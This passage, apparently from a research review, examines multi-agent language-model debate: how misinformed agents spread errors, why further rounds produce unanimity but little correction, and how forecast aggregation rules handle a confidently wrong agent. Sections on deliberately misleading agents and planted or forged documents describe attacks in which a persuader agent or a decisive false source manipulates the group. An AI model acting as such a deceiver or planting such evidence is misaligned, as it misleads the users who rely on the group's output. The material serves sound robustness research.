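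When at least two of the three agents were misinformed, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B did better in debate on every task, by up to 0.24 under voting and 0.29 under consensus. Llama-3.3-70B improved on ETHICS, and also on Complex Web Questions when all three agents were misinformed, but it stayed below the baseline on WinoGrande throughout.

These gains are surprising where all three agents have read the same false passage, since none of them has better evidence to share. Perhaps the exchange gives the model more chances to recall what it already knows. The gains may also come partly from the prompts, since Becker and colleagues matched the number of exposed agents but not the position of the passage. In the debates, the passage appears in the description of the agent's role, while in the baseline it comes after the question, where it may have more influence.

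Even with these gains, a debate among three misinformed agents was 0.16 to 0.45 less accurate than a single answer from an uninformed agent. Neither voting nor debate offset this loss, because each changed accuracy by at most 0.04 when no agent had read a false passage. Debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the baseline.

True private evidence seems to spread more easily than false evidence, at least when the other agents know enough about the subject to recognise a good argument. This is encouraging for systems that divide their evidence among agents. On WinoGrande, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent did only 25% to 28% of the damage from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on Complex Web Questions, where GLM-4.7-Flash showed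 none.

### How the false answer spread

A lone misinformed agent could damage a debate by being unusually persuasive or by disagreeing unusually often. Becker and colleagues separate the two with an adoption rate, which measures how often an uninformed agent that disagrees with another agent holds the other agent's answer one turn later. The table gives the range of this rate across the three models between the first and second turns.

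| Task | Adoption of the misinformed agent's answer | Adoption of a dissenting uninformed agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Web Questions | 0.10–0.32 | 0.26–0.39 |
| ETHICS | 0.20–0.25 | 0.48–0.50 |
| WinoGrande | 0.18–0.28 | 0.44–0.71 |

The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than its peers, and usually less. This is partly because an uninformed agent that dissents is usually right. Between the second and third turns, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness.

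At the start, the misinformed agent disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. Disagreeing more often can lead more peers to switch to its answer, even if it persuades a smaller share of those it disagrees with. For example, if a misinformed agent disagrees with 70% of its peers and persuades a quarter of those, 17.5% of its peers switch to its answer. If an uninformed agent disagrees with 15% and persuades 40% of those, only 6% switch. In the actual debates, peers switched towards the misinformed agent's answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, and towards an uninformed agent's answer 0.03 to 0.15 times.

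Speaking order also mattered. Peers who disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 0% to 17% of cases when it spoke first in each turn, 8% to 33% when it spoke second, and 24% to 62% when it spoke last. This is likely because each agent had to improve a draft solution, and the last speaker of one turn supplied the draft for the next. InfoDelphi avoids this problem because its agents all forecast at the same time in each round.

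A fixed speaking order can also mislead researchers about how persuasive an agent is. In one set of MINT debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last, and on Complex Web Questions, Llama agents adopted its answer 60 percentage points more often than an uninformed peer's. The misinformed agent's apparently exceptional persuasiveness disappeared when Becker and colleagues varied its speaking position from question to question.

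The agents in these debates did not polarise, because misinformed and uninformed agents moved towards each other. On ETHICS, the share of misinformed agents holding the intended wrong answer fell from 0.53–0.64 in the first turn to 0.31–0.47 in the third, while the share of uninformed agents holding it rose from 0.16 to 0.26–0.31. Discussion therefore corrected some agents that had read the false passage and misled some that had not. The analysis covers only the agents' answers and not their probabilities, so it cannot show whether those that still disagreed had become more confident.

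All the agents in a MINT debate are copies of one model, and influence may work differently in mixed groups. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three different models examined photographs of plants, with no planted evidence. Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as grounds for changing a verdict. The study concludes that influence is unrelated to accuracy. But the 324 citations are a count rather than an adoption rate, so Grok may have changed many verdicts mainly because it disagreed often, as the misinformed agents did in MINT.

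### Voting, the last speaker and larger groups

With one misinformed agent out of three, voting was 0.06 to 0.13 more accurate than letting the last speaker decide on ETHICS for every model and on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS-120B. The difference came mainly from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last. With three misinformed agents, the last speaker's answer was as accurate as the vote or better, by up to 0.09. Becker and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read the whole exchange combines the answers better than a vote on the answers alone.

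They also ran debates among five agents on WinoGrande, with zero to five of them misinformed. Accuracy fell from 0.75–0.87 with no misinformed agents to 0.37–0.58 with five. The last speaker's answer was at least as accurate as the vote in all but two of the configurations, even when few agents were misinformed. Group size may explain part of the change from the three-agent debates, because a lone misinformed agent speaks last in one debate in five instead of one in three. For GLM-4.7-Flash, most of the last speaker's advantage arose because any final answer that the scoring program could not read counted as a lost vote.

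Where uninformed agents were in the majority, they usually won by outvoting the misinformed agents rather than convincing them. Of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer, 10% to 36% ended with the right one. For Llama-3.3-70B, this rate rose from 15% with two uninformed peers to 36% with four, while for GPT-OSS-120B it hardly changed with the number of peers. A misinformed agent can therefore remain unconvinced even when the group answers correctly, and it may repeat the error in its next task.

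A developer who wants to use the safer rule needs to estimate how many agents are misinformed. This is hard when evidence is private, because nobody sees all the documents.

### How far the MINT results apply

The size of the losses depends on how the passages were selected. On the two tasks with only two possible answers, verified passages harmed a single agent three to seven times as much as unverified ones. A group that encounters ordinary false text would therefore probably lose less than the groups in the debates did.

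Every misinformed agent in a debate read the same passage, so two of them formed a majority that shared one error, as if a false story had reached two agents in InfoDelphi. Separate false documents might lead agents to different wrong answers, and there might then be no majority. But on a yes-or-no question, separate false documents can still push agents to the same side.

MINT is an imperfect model of divided evidence because its uninformed agents had no documents and could oppose the false claim only with the model's general knowledge. Agents with sound documents of their own might resist better. If the archive agent claims that the chief executive's position is secure, for example, the news agent can answer with a specific report about the search firm. But MINT's questions concern facts and common sense, which a model can often answer from general knowledge. It can't do that when asked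 in October who will run a company in December, so forecasting agents might depend more on what their peers tell them and resist less.

Becker and colleagues did not test forecasts, mixed groups of models or debates where the speaking order changes between turns. Their three open-weight models are also weaker than current frontier models, and it is unclear from the single-agent results how much that matters. GPT-6 Astra resisted misleading collection dates, but a single planted article made every frontier model in *The Synthetic Web* less accurate.

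### Agents that mean to mislead

An honest agent that has read a false passage may stop relying on it when its peers object, as some did in MINT, but a deliberate persuader will keep arguing whatever the others say. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific Reports*) reports that one such persuader in a debate among language models can lower the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increase agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The main danger in this setting is therefore that the group will agree on a wrong answer, rather than that it will remain divided.

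Neither adding agents or rounds nor putting simple defences in the prompt reliably reduced the effect. In MINT, however, a one-sentence warning that information might be unreliable recovered part of the lost accuracy. Kraidia and colleagues also found that retrieval can make a persuader's flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the retrieved material is poor. An agent with private documents may likewise gain credibility by citing a source that no other agent can open and check.

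These percentages do not measure how much of the harm came from persuasion. An agent that always gives a wrong answer deprives the group of a correct vote even if it persuades no one. To measure its influence on the others, researchers would need a baseline like MINT's, a vote without discussion among the same number of honest and dishonest agents. The rise in agreement on wrong answers does suggest that it influenced other agents.

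Speaking order also appears to matter when an agent deliberately deceives another. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader solves engineering problems with an adviser that gives misleading advice, and the standard prompt warns the leader about it. The study lists the number and order of the agents among the main influences on the outcome.

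How much the other agents can find out for themselves may matter as much as the misleading agent's intentions. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the agents that the lying witness misled could not work out the object's final location from general knowledge. A forecasting agent is in a similar position when a peer reports the contents of a private document, whether the peer is lying or believed what it read.

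## Why further rounds seldom correct a shared error

In most experiments, further rounds of debate have produced much more agreement and confidence than correction. Developers who add rounds hope that a misled group will correct itself, since an agent might mention a fact it had left out or find the flaw in a peer's argument.

### A model of debate without new information

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) explains this with a mathematical model in which debate does not, on average, change an agent's probability of being right. An agent's belief is a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, that work like counts of evidence. An agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one answers correctly with probability 6/10. Formally, the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts, then draws its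 answer from those probabilities. The first draw represents the agent's uncertainty about the question, and the second represents the randomness in how a language model generates text.

In each round, every agent sees the answers from the round before, including its own, and updates its counts:

new count for an answer = old count + number of agents that gave this answer

If five agents all start with counts of 6 and 4, three of them answer correctly on average. The expected new counts are then 9 and 6, and the expected belief is 9/15, which is still 0.6. In a single debate, four agents may answer correctly, which raises everyone's belief to 0.67, or only two may, which lowers it to 0.53. These changes cancel out over many debates. The belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

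In general, suppose an agent has belief p and a total count of A, and sees n answers from agents whose average belief is also p. The expected number of right answers is np, so the agent's expected new belief is (Ap + np)/(A + n), which equals p. The same argument applies in every later round.

The model resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. Nothing in this process favours the colour that represents the truth. The mix of colours may change a lot at first, but it settles as the urn fills, because each new ball changes the mix less.

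Agents in the model become more confident on average but not more accurate. In the example, belief starts 0.10 away from 0.5 and is on average 0.107 away after one round, because some groups drift past 0.5 and begin to gain confidence in the wrong answer. The probability that a majority vote is right also falls slightly, from 0.683 before the round to 0.675 after it, because all five agents have reacted to the same answers and so drift together.

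Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote among enough independent agents is almost certain to be right, provided the right answer is the one each agent is most likely to give. A shared error breaks this condition. If each of the five agents starts with counts of 4 for the right answer and 6 for the wrong one, the vote is right with probability 0.32, and adding voters lowers that probability. Debate doesn't help either, because the expected belief in the right answer stays at 0.4 however many rounds follow.

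### How well the model fits

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks. For Qwen, average accuracy was 0.721 for a single agent, 0.738 for the best form of debate and 0.769 for a vote without debate. For Llama, the figures were 0.620, 0.699 and 0.724. Longer debates tended to be less accurate. In Qwen debates where every agent saw every answer, average accuracy fell from 0.738 after two rounds to 0.705 after five.

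The evidence that belief stays constant is weaker. From round one to round five, the mean accuracy of individual Qwen agents stayed at 0.80 on professional medicine but fell from 0.494 to 0.405 on formal logic. The records also begin at round one, when Qwen agents had a mean accuracy of 0.54 on arithmetic, compared with 0.81 for single agents without debate. If round one means the first exchange, as the paper's notation suggests, accuracy levelled off only after a large drop.

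Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may be due to how researchers extracted the agents' answers. With an earlier study's extraction method, debate scored 0.753 on grade-school mathematics and voting scored 0.670. When Choi and colleagues made answers easier to extract by telling agents to finish with the answer in a fixed format, voting scored 0.940 and debate scored 0.887.

They also changed the rules of debate to find out what it was missing. When agents that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate, accuracy on formal logic rose from 0.50 to 0.68. That rule requires knowing the right answer, so they tried a practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority. This was more accurate than ordinary debate, but on average still less accurate than a vote without discussion. The substitute would also make a shared error permanent, because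 agents in a wrong majority would never change their answers.

### What divided evidence changes

The proof requires an agent's peers to have the same average belief as the agent. Copies of one model with the same documents roughly meet this condition, but agents with different documents do not. Choi and colleagues cover this case with a second result. If every agent sees every answer and all have the same total count, the group's average belief is still a martingale, although individual beliefs are not.

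In the chief executive example, the news, filings and archive agents start at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95. If each has a total count of 10, their expected beliefs after one round are 0.27, 0.34 and 0.84. These are closer together, but their average is still 0.48.

The average moves if one agent's belief is firmer than the others'. With a total count of 30, the archive agent would fall only to 0.91 while its peers rose as before, and the average would increase to 0.51. If the archive agent ignored its peers and kept answering at 0.95, the average belief of the other two would rise from 0.25 to about 0.50 after ten rounds and continue towards 0.95, because they would count the same stale articles as new evidence every round. An equally stubborn agent with sound documents would pull them towards the truth.

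A larger gap in the model is that its agents exchange only answers. In a real debate, the news agent can mention that the board has hired a search firm, which the archive agent could not have learned from its own articles. When evidence is divided between agents in this way, debate can make the average belief much more accurate or much less accurate, as in the earlier cases of self-correction and false consensus.

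### How three agents come to count as one

Debate can make agents fail together even when it barely changes their accuracy. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this in groups of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. To separate the effect of communication from that of extra thinking time, they compared debate with reflection, in which the agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers.

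They express the result as a number of effective voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The group has three effective voters when the agents' errors are independent (ρ = 0) and one when the agents are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1).

On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, while reflection left 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula, the correlation was 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. About 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous by then, compared with roughly 36% of the reflecting groups.

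When the number of effective voters is low, the second and third agents' agreement adds almost no evidence. A low number does not prove that debate did harm, because agents that always agree count as one voter however often they are right. The evidence of harm is that, after three rounds, all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often in debate than in reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. Compared with a vote on the agents' first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 for Llama.

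When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it adopted the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. This corrects a lone mistaken agent, but when the majority is wrong, the only correct agent switches to the wrong answer.

When agents change their answer, they often seem to choose the new one before they reason about it. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing anything. Among Qwen agents that changed their answer during debate, 65.4% already gave the answer they would eventually write, compared with 22.3% during reflection. The gap was smaller for Llama (52.4% and 35.4%). Much of the reasoning in later rounds may therefore justify a choice the agents have already made, which would make it unlikely to expose a shared error.

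### How wrong answers become unanimous

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tracked this loss of disagreement round by round. Seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. In each debate round, every model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each. Shu could check every verdict by running the programs on a full set of tests.

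Among 291 programs with readable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first round of debate and reached 99.3% by the third. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge disagreed on 16 of them. Three rounds of debate corrected two of these errors and introduced no new ones, but the panels ended up unanimous on the 22 that remained.

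The debate therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it removed the disagreement that had marked two thirds of the errors as doubtful. It also made the verdicts harder to change with one outside check. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before debate, this could correct the verdict on two programs, depending on whose vote it replaced, but after any round of debate it changed no verdicts.

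To find out why the judges converged, Shu repeated the first round with different information. The table covers the 280 programs that had readable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous panels afterwards |
|---|---|
| No second judgement | 43.2% |
| No peers, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
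| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Simply asking the models to reconsider produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity, probably because they apply similar standards for correct code and so give the same default answer. Peers mainly affected which way a judge moved. In the full debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had seen. When the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes still followed the majority. Adding reasons to the verdicts increased unanimity by only another 4.3 percentage points.

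Batra and colleagues, by contrast, found that peers influenced an agent mostly through their reasoning. A Qwen agent's log-odds moved towards its peers' answer by 1.31 when it saw only their reasoning, and by 0.59 when it saw only their final answers. This is compatible with Shu's result, because reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports, and Shu measured how much reasons add once judges know the verdicts. Shu's judges also saw only short extracts.

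The judges differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. Between the first two judgements, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. In a group with divided evidence, it could therefore matter which model receives the bad document, because a model that rarely changes its answer would keep the error and continue to influence the others.

Shu's figures describe mostly easy cases, because the study dropped a program if any judge's reply was unreadable, which happened most often when the panel was closely divided. In the full set of 600 programs, only 25.0% of the first verdicts were unanimous. The pattern held without Doubao-Seed-1.6, which accounted for most of the dropped programs, and a smaller test on mathematics problems gave a similar result.

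### What failed debates have in common

Pitre and colleagues looked for where debates go wrong. They collected 3,211 debates on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming, all of which lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Language models sorted the errors in each transcript into six broad kinds, and one debate could contain several. On 200 debates that people also labelled, the models' labels agreed well with the human ones (an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

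Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. In a recovery failure, the group has a chance to repair an error, such as a correction or a visible disagreement, but does not use it. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from something. The comparison with 500 successful debates, which excludes programming tasks and adjusts for the mix of subjects, is more useful.

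| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery (not repairing an error) | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus (settling too early, or on shifting grounds) | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination (poor moderation, roles or procedure) | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning (misreading the task or guessing) | 35% | 35% |
| Evidence and tools (missing or misusing sources) | 39% | 38% |
| Communication (not challenging or informing peers) | 35% | 18% |

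Successful groups misread tasks and misused evidence about as often as failed ones, but they recovered from these errors more often. The largest difference was in persistent wrong framing, a recovery failure in which agents keep their original interpretation after a correction has appeared. It occurred in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

These differences are probably overstated, because the instructions for labelling failed debates presupposed a failure, while those for successful debates did not reveal the outcome. A labeller who knows that a group failed will look harder for the missed correction. However, this bias can't easily explain why reasoning and evidence errors were equally common in failed and successful debates.

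New errors peaked in round two, when agents first saw one another's answers. Reasoning errors dominated round one, consensus errors became more common in round two, and recovery failures made up a growing share of errors in later rounds. This order is partly unavoidable, because agents that answer alone cannot agree too early or ignore a peer's correction. Still, it fits Shu's finding that most of the convergence happens immediately, which leaves the group little disagreement to work on in later rounds.

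Agents also became more confident as debates went on, whether or not they were right. In debates that ended wrong, their self-reported confidence rose by 10.49 points, from about 79 out of 100 to about 89. In debates that ended right, it rose by 5.54 points, from about 88 to about 93. Wrong groups had more room to rise because they started lower. Confidence became a poorer guide to correctness as the gap between wrong and right groups shrank from about nine points to four. Prasad and Nguyen's models, which had to argue for assigned sides, also grew more confident while disagreeing, so agreement is not the only cause of rising confidence.

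Access to evidence mattered far more than group size. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, retrieving documents reduced failures from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups overruled correct minority answers more often. The retrieval result shows that outside information helps a debate, but the agents had the documents from the start, so it does not show that retrieval can correct an error the group has already agreed on.

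### Debates that improved accuracy

The same collection contains evidence in favour of discussion. Across the six non-programming datasets, the initial majority was right in 38.7% of debates and the final answer in 55.8%. Groups overturned about a third of wrong majorities and about a tenth of right ones. Accuracy rose on five of the datasets but fell from 70.5% to 61.5% on the sixth, which asked for ethical judgements.

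These groups often combined models of very different ability, ranging from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, so a weak majority could learn from one strong member. Groups made of copies of one model, as in the experiments of Choi and colleagues, have no stronger member to learn from. Some of the improvement may also have come from agents that had not answered at first, since 46.3% of debates contained at least one "unknown" reply.

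Choi and colleagues also found small gains. When they told the agents to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, the agents answered up to 84.2% of professional medicine questions correctly with debate, compared with 82.4% with voting, a difference of five questions out of 272.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied a different kind of debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known science and technology, and a judge who took no part chose between them. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). It did not improve when a single model argued for one answer, which suggests that hearing both sides helped.

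Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. In other runs, Carro and colleagues gave judges a false general belief about the topic, which made them much like an agent that has read a bad document. After the debate, the accuracy of misled Gemini 2.5 Pro judges rose from 3.5% to only 20.2%, and that of misled Claude Sonnet 4 judges fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

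Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges deliberate after the debate. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006) in panels of seven drawn from different models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a drop that could be chance. In the panels of copies, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer in 16.5% of cases, compared with 8.6% for judges in a wrong minority. In the mixed panels, correct minorities gave up their answer in 11.1% of cases and wrong minorities in 27.8%. Mixing models may therefore make agents more responsive to the truth, although the mixed panels also had varied personas, which could account for part of the difference.

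In these two-sided debates, one debater always defends the right answer and is usually a more capable model than the judge, but a group that shares an error has no such advocate. The misinformed groups in Becker and colleagues' study often did better in debate than in a vote, but they could draw on general knowledge that contradicted the false passage. Without a source of contrary information, another round only repeats the view the agents already share.

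### What carries over to private evidence

Choi et al., Batra et al. and Shu gave every agent the same question and materials, and Carro et al. showed every judge on a panel the same debate. In some of Pitre et al.'s groups, agents had different roles or different access to information. In 9% of the failed debates in that study, agents ignored or did not share a relevant document or tool result. None of the five studies gave agents separate documents and made some of those documents unreliable.

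Agents with private evidence will probably still be drawn towards the majority, because Shu's judges followed it even when the verdicts were random. A second look alone should cause less convergence, since each agent would reread different documents. The agents may also hold out longer, as InfoDelphi's did when BM25 divided the evidence. The number of effective voters might therefore fall more slowly than in Batra's groups, but nobody appears to have measured it with private evidence.

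When agents hold different evidence, one may privately hold a fact that exposes another's error, and each further round gives it a chance to share that fact. But in Bauer and Haret's model, agents disclose evidence only while they disagree with the majority, so if all the agents agree early, the one holding the fact may never share it, however many rounds follow.

A bad document can also keep misleading an agent, because an InfoDelphi agent with a stale article rereads it in round two while deciding whether to believe its peers. InfoDelphi's forecasts got worse with a third round, but this is only weak evidence that extra rounds do harm, because Li and colleagues compared single runs and did not use deliberately bad documents.

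## How conflicting forecasts are combined

When agents still disagree at the end of a discussion, the aggregation rule determines how much a bad document affects the final forecast. The rules give very different results when one agent is confidently wrong, but in ordinary conditions the choice may hardly matter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts per question and reported Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1138 for the median, and 0.1142 for a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts.

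### Four rules and one stale forecast

Suppose n agents give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and let Lᵢ be the log-odds of pᵢ. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability. InfoDelphi uses the last of these four rules:

- Arithmetic mean: (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n
- Median: the middle forecast when they are in order, or the average of the middle two if n is even
- Mean log-odds: σ((L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n)
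- Confidence-weighted pool: σ((|L₁|L₁ + … + |Lₙ|Lₙ)/(|L₁| + … + |Lₙ|))

In the confidence-weighted pool, each agent's weight is the absolute value of its log-odds, so an agent that forecasts 0.5 has no weight and an agent that forecasts near 0 or 1 has a large weight.

Suppose the three agents now forecast the probability that the chief executive will leave by 31 December, and she does leave. The news agent and the filings agent have good evidence and both give 0.70. The archive agent has only last year's articles and gives 0.02.

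| Rule | Combined forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.473 | 0.277 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.325 | 0.456 |
| Confidence-weighted pool | 0.079 | 0.848 |

A constant answer of 0.5 would have had a squared error of 0.25, so only the median does better than knowing nothing.

The agents' log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and, for the archive agent, −3.89. A simple average already gives the archive agent a large influence, because log-odds grow quickly in magnitude as a forecast approaches 0 or 1. The confidence-weighted pool also weights each agent's log-odds by their absolute value, so it counts confidence twice. The archive agent gets 70% of the total weight, and the pooled log-odds are (0.85² + 0.85² − 3.89²)/5.59, or about −2.45.

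When two agents forecast 0.70, a single dissenter pulls the arithmetic mean below 0.5 only if its forecast is below 0.10. The threshold is about 0.16 for the mean log-odds and 0.23 for the confidence-weighted pool. Adding agents with good evidence can correct the result, but many may be needed. Outweighing one agent at 0.02 takes two agents at 0.70 under the median, three under the arithmetic mean, five under the mean log-odds and 22 under the confidence-weighted pool.

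A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so a system needs a special rule for it. The rule in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) returns 0 if at least one forecast is 0 and none is 1. Under this rule, one agent with a sufficiently convincing false document can decide the result alone. Limiting forecasts to a range such as 0.02 to 0.98 prevents this, but the example above shows that a forecast of 0.02 can still be extreme enough to distort the combined forecast.

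### Opposite forecasts that cancel out

If one agent forecasts 0.95 and another forecasts 0.05, all four rules give 0.50. Two agents with no relevant information would also get a combined forecast of 0.50. (If both forecast exactly 0.5, the confidence-weighted formula divides zero by zero, so the system has to supply the 0.50 separately.) A user who sees only the combined forecast can't tell whether the agents were polarised or uninformed.

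A combined forecast of 0.50 is correct if both agents have sound, independent evidence and started from even odds, because their likelihood ratios of 19 and 1/19 cancel. It is also a fair summary if one agent has bad evidence and the user has no idea which, but then it is worth finding out. If the agent with sound evidence is well calibrated, meaning that events it forecasts at 0.95 happen 95% of the time, identifying it would lower the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.0475. The user could not improve an ignorant panel's forecast this way, because neither agent has evidence worth checking.

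A system should therefore report the spread of the forecasts as well as the combined forecast. With three agents, it can list all three forecasts. The first-round forecasts are worth including too, because agents can converge during discussion without resolving their disagreement, as they did in Shu's panels. In the earlier example of false consensus, the final forecasts look like solid agreement, but the first-round forecasts ranged from 0.20 to 0.95.

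### The evidence for confidence weighting

Li and colleagues weight agents by confidence because they expect an agent with stronger private evidence to make a more extreme forecast. When they sorted forecasts into quarters by distance from 0.5, accuracy rose from 62.7% in the least extreme quarter to 94.7% in the most extreme, and the Brier score improved from 0.235 to 0.052. With uniform weights, InfoDelphi's Brier score worsened from 0.178 to 0.196 and its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 74.9%.

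The same weighting that lets the archive agent overturn two sound forecasts can also help a well-informed minority prevail. In the first token sale described earlier, the agents began at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.01, and the one at 0.01 was right. If the system had combined these first-round forecasts without discussion, the median would have been 0.93, the arithmetic mean 0.64 and the mean log-odds 0.62. Only the confidence-weighted pool, at 0.45, would have been on the correct side of 0.5.

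*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some further support. It sampled 16 answers per prompt from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks and weighted each answer by the model's stated confidence. This beat an unweighted vote, and stating confidence as a score from 0 to 10 worked better than using three verbal levels. The researchers describe the test as an illustration and recommend checking the method in the intended setting. All 16 answers came from the same prompt, so none relied on worse documents than the others.

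The InfoDelphi evidence is weaker than it looks because the quarters mix forecasts from different questions. An easy question probably makes all three agents extreme and correct, which raises accuracy in the top quarter but does not show which agent to believe when they disagree. To justify the weighting, Li and colleagues would need to show that when two agents disagree about the same question, the more extreme one is usually right. The pattern also does not justify counting confidence twice, since any reasonably calibrated forecaster is right more often at 0.95 than at 0.60, and the mean log-odds already accounts for that.

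The comparison with uniform weights also changed both the weights and the scale, because the uniform version averages probabilities while the confidence-weighted pool averages log-odds. The improvement of 0.018 could therefore come from the weights, the scale or both. Li and colleagues do not report a score for the equally weighted mean of log-odds, which would separate the two effects. The improvement is also only about twice the standard deviation between runs (0.009), which matters if the two scores came from separate runs.

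The tested system may not have followed the published formula exactly. In the MegaETH example, the final forecasts were 0.11, 0.08 and 0.08, and the paper reports a combined forecast of 0.06. The formula gives 0.09, and a weighted average of these forecasts can't be below 0.08.

For the same reason, none of the four rules increases confidence when agents with separate evidence reach the same conclusion. Adding the agents' log-odds instead of averaging them does, but it counts any evidence they share more than once. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) reduced this overcounting with a trained discount.

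### Extreme forecasts from bad evidence

An agent's log-odds measure how strong its evidence would be if the evidence were sound. A genuine regulatory filing and a good forgery can move an agent equally far, so they can't be told apart by how extreme the agent's forecast is. Someone who plants a document can make it as decisive as they like, and confidence weighting then gives more weight to the agent that read it. Models do not reliably become less sure when their evidence is unsound, as the misled agents in *The Synthetic Web* showed.

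Confidence measured from the probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes has a similar weakness. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that retrieved documents inflate these probabilities in search agents, an effect it calls copy-inflation. Votes weighted by these probabilities therefore partly reflect the documents' influence. InfoDelphi uses probabilities that the agents state outright, which copy-inflation may not affect in the same way.

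With a small amount of bad evidence, extreme forecasts would still tend to be more accurate than moderate ones. Suppose the most extreme quarter of forecasts is right 94.7% of the time with ordinary documents, and bad documents then add extreme forecasts that are always wrong. The added forecasts would have to make up about a third of all extreme forecasts to bring their accuracy down to 62.7%, the rate for the least extreme quarter. But weights matter most when one extreme agent opposes several moderate ones, and misled agents are likely to be overrepresented in those cases. Confidence could therefore predict accuracy in a system's past data even if the system follows the wrong agent in many disputes.

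Pitre and colleagues found that their agents grew more confident even in debates that ended in a wrong answer. They recommend that developers not use self-reported confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop a debate.

### Weights based on past reliability

Developers can instead weight agents by their past performance. Peng and colleagues fit weights to past forecasts, and three other groups have tested versions of this. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, score models on questions with known answers. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, look up similar past debates, and Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable Policy*, keep a table of past grades.

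| Proposal | What it estimates | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | The weights that would have given the best Brier score | Hundreds of resolved questions that all the models forecast |
| Zheng and Zhang | How much probability each model gives to correct answers in a subject | Questions with known answers in every subject |
| Jin and colleagues | How often an agent was right when it gave similar answers in similar debates | Past debates, with a signal of whether each agent was right |
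| Yao and colleagues | Each agent's average grade on a type of task, with its uncertainty | Past answers graded by a committee of language models |

Peng and colleagues combined pairs of models on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, and compared each pair with a stronger single model. A weighted average with learned weights did at least as well as the stronger model for 28.1% of 1,121 pairs, compared with 6.2% for the simple mean. Learning the weights helped less on the log-odds scale, where the figures were 7.5% with learned weights and 4.6% with the simple mean. Some of the advantage of learned weights may arise because the main test split the data by subquestion, so parts of one question could appear in both the training and test sets.

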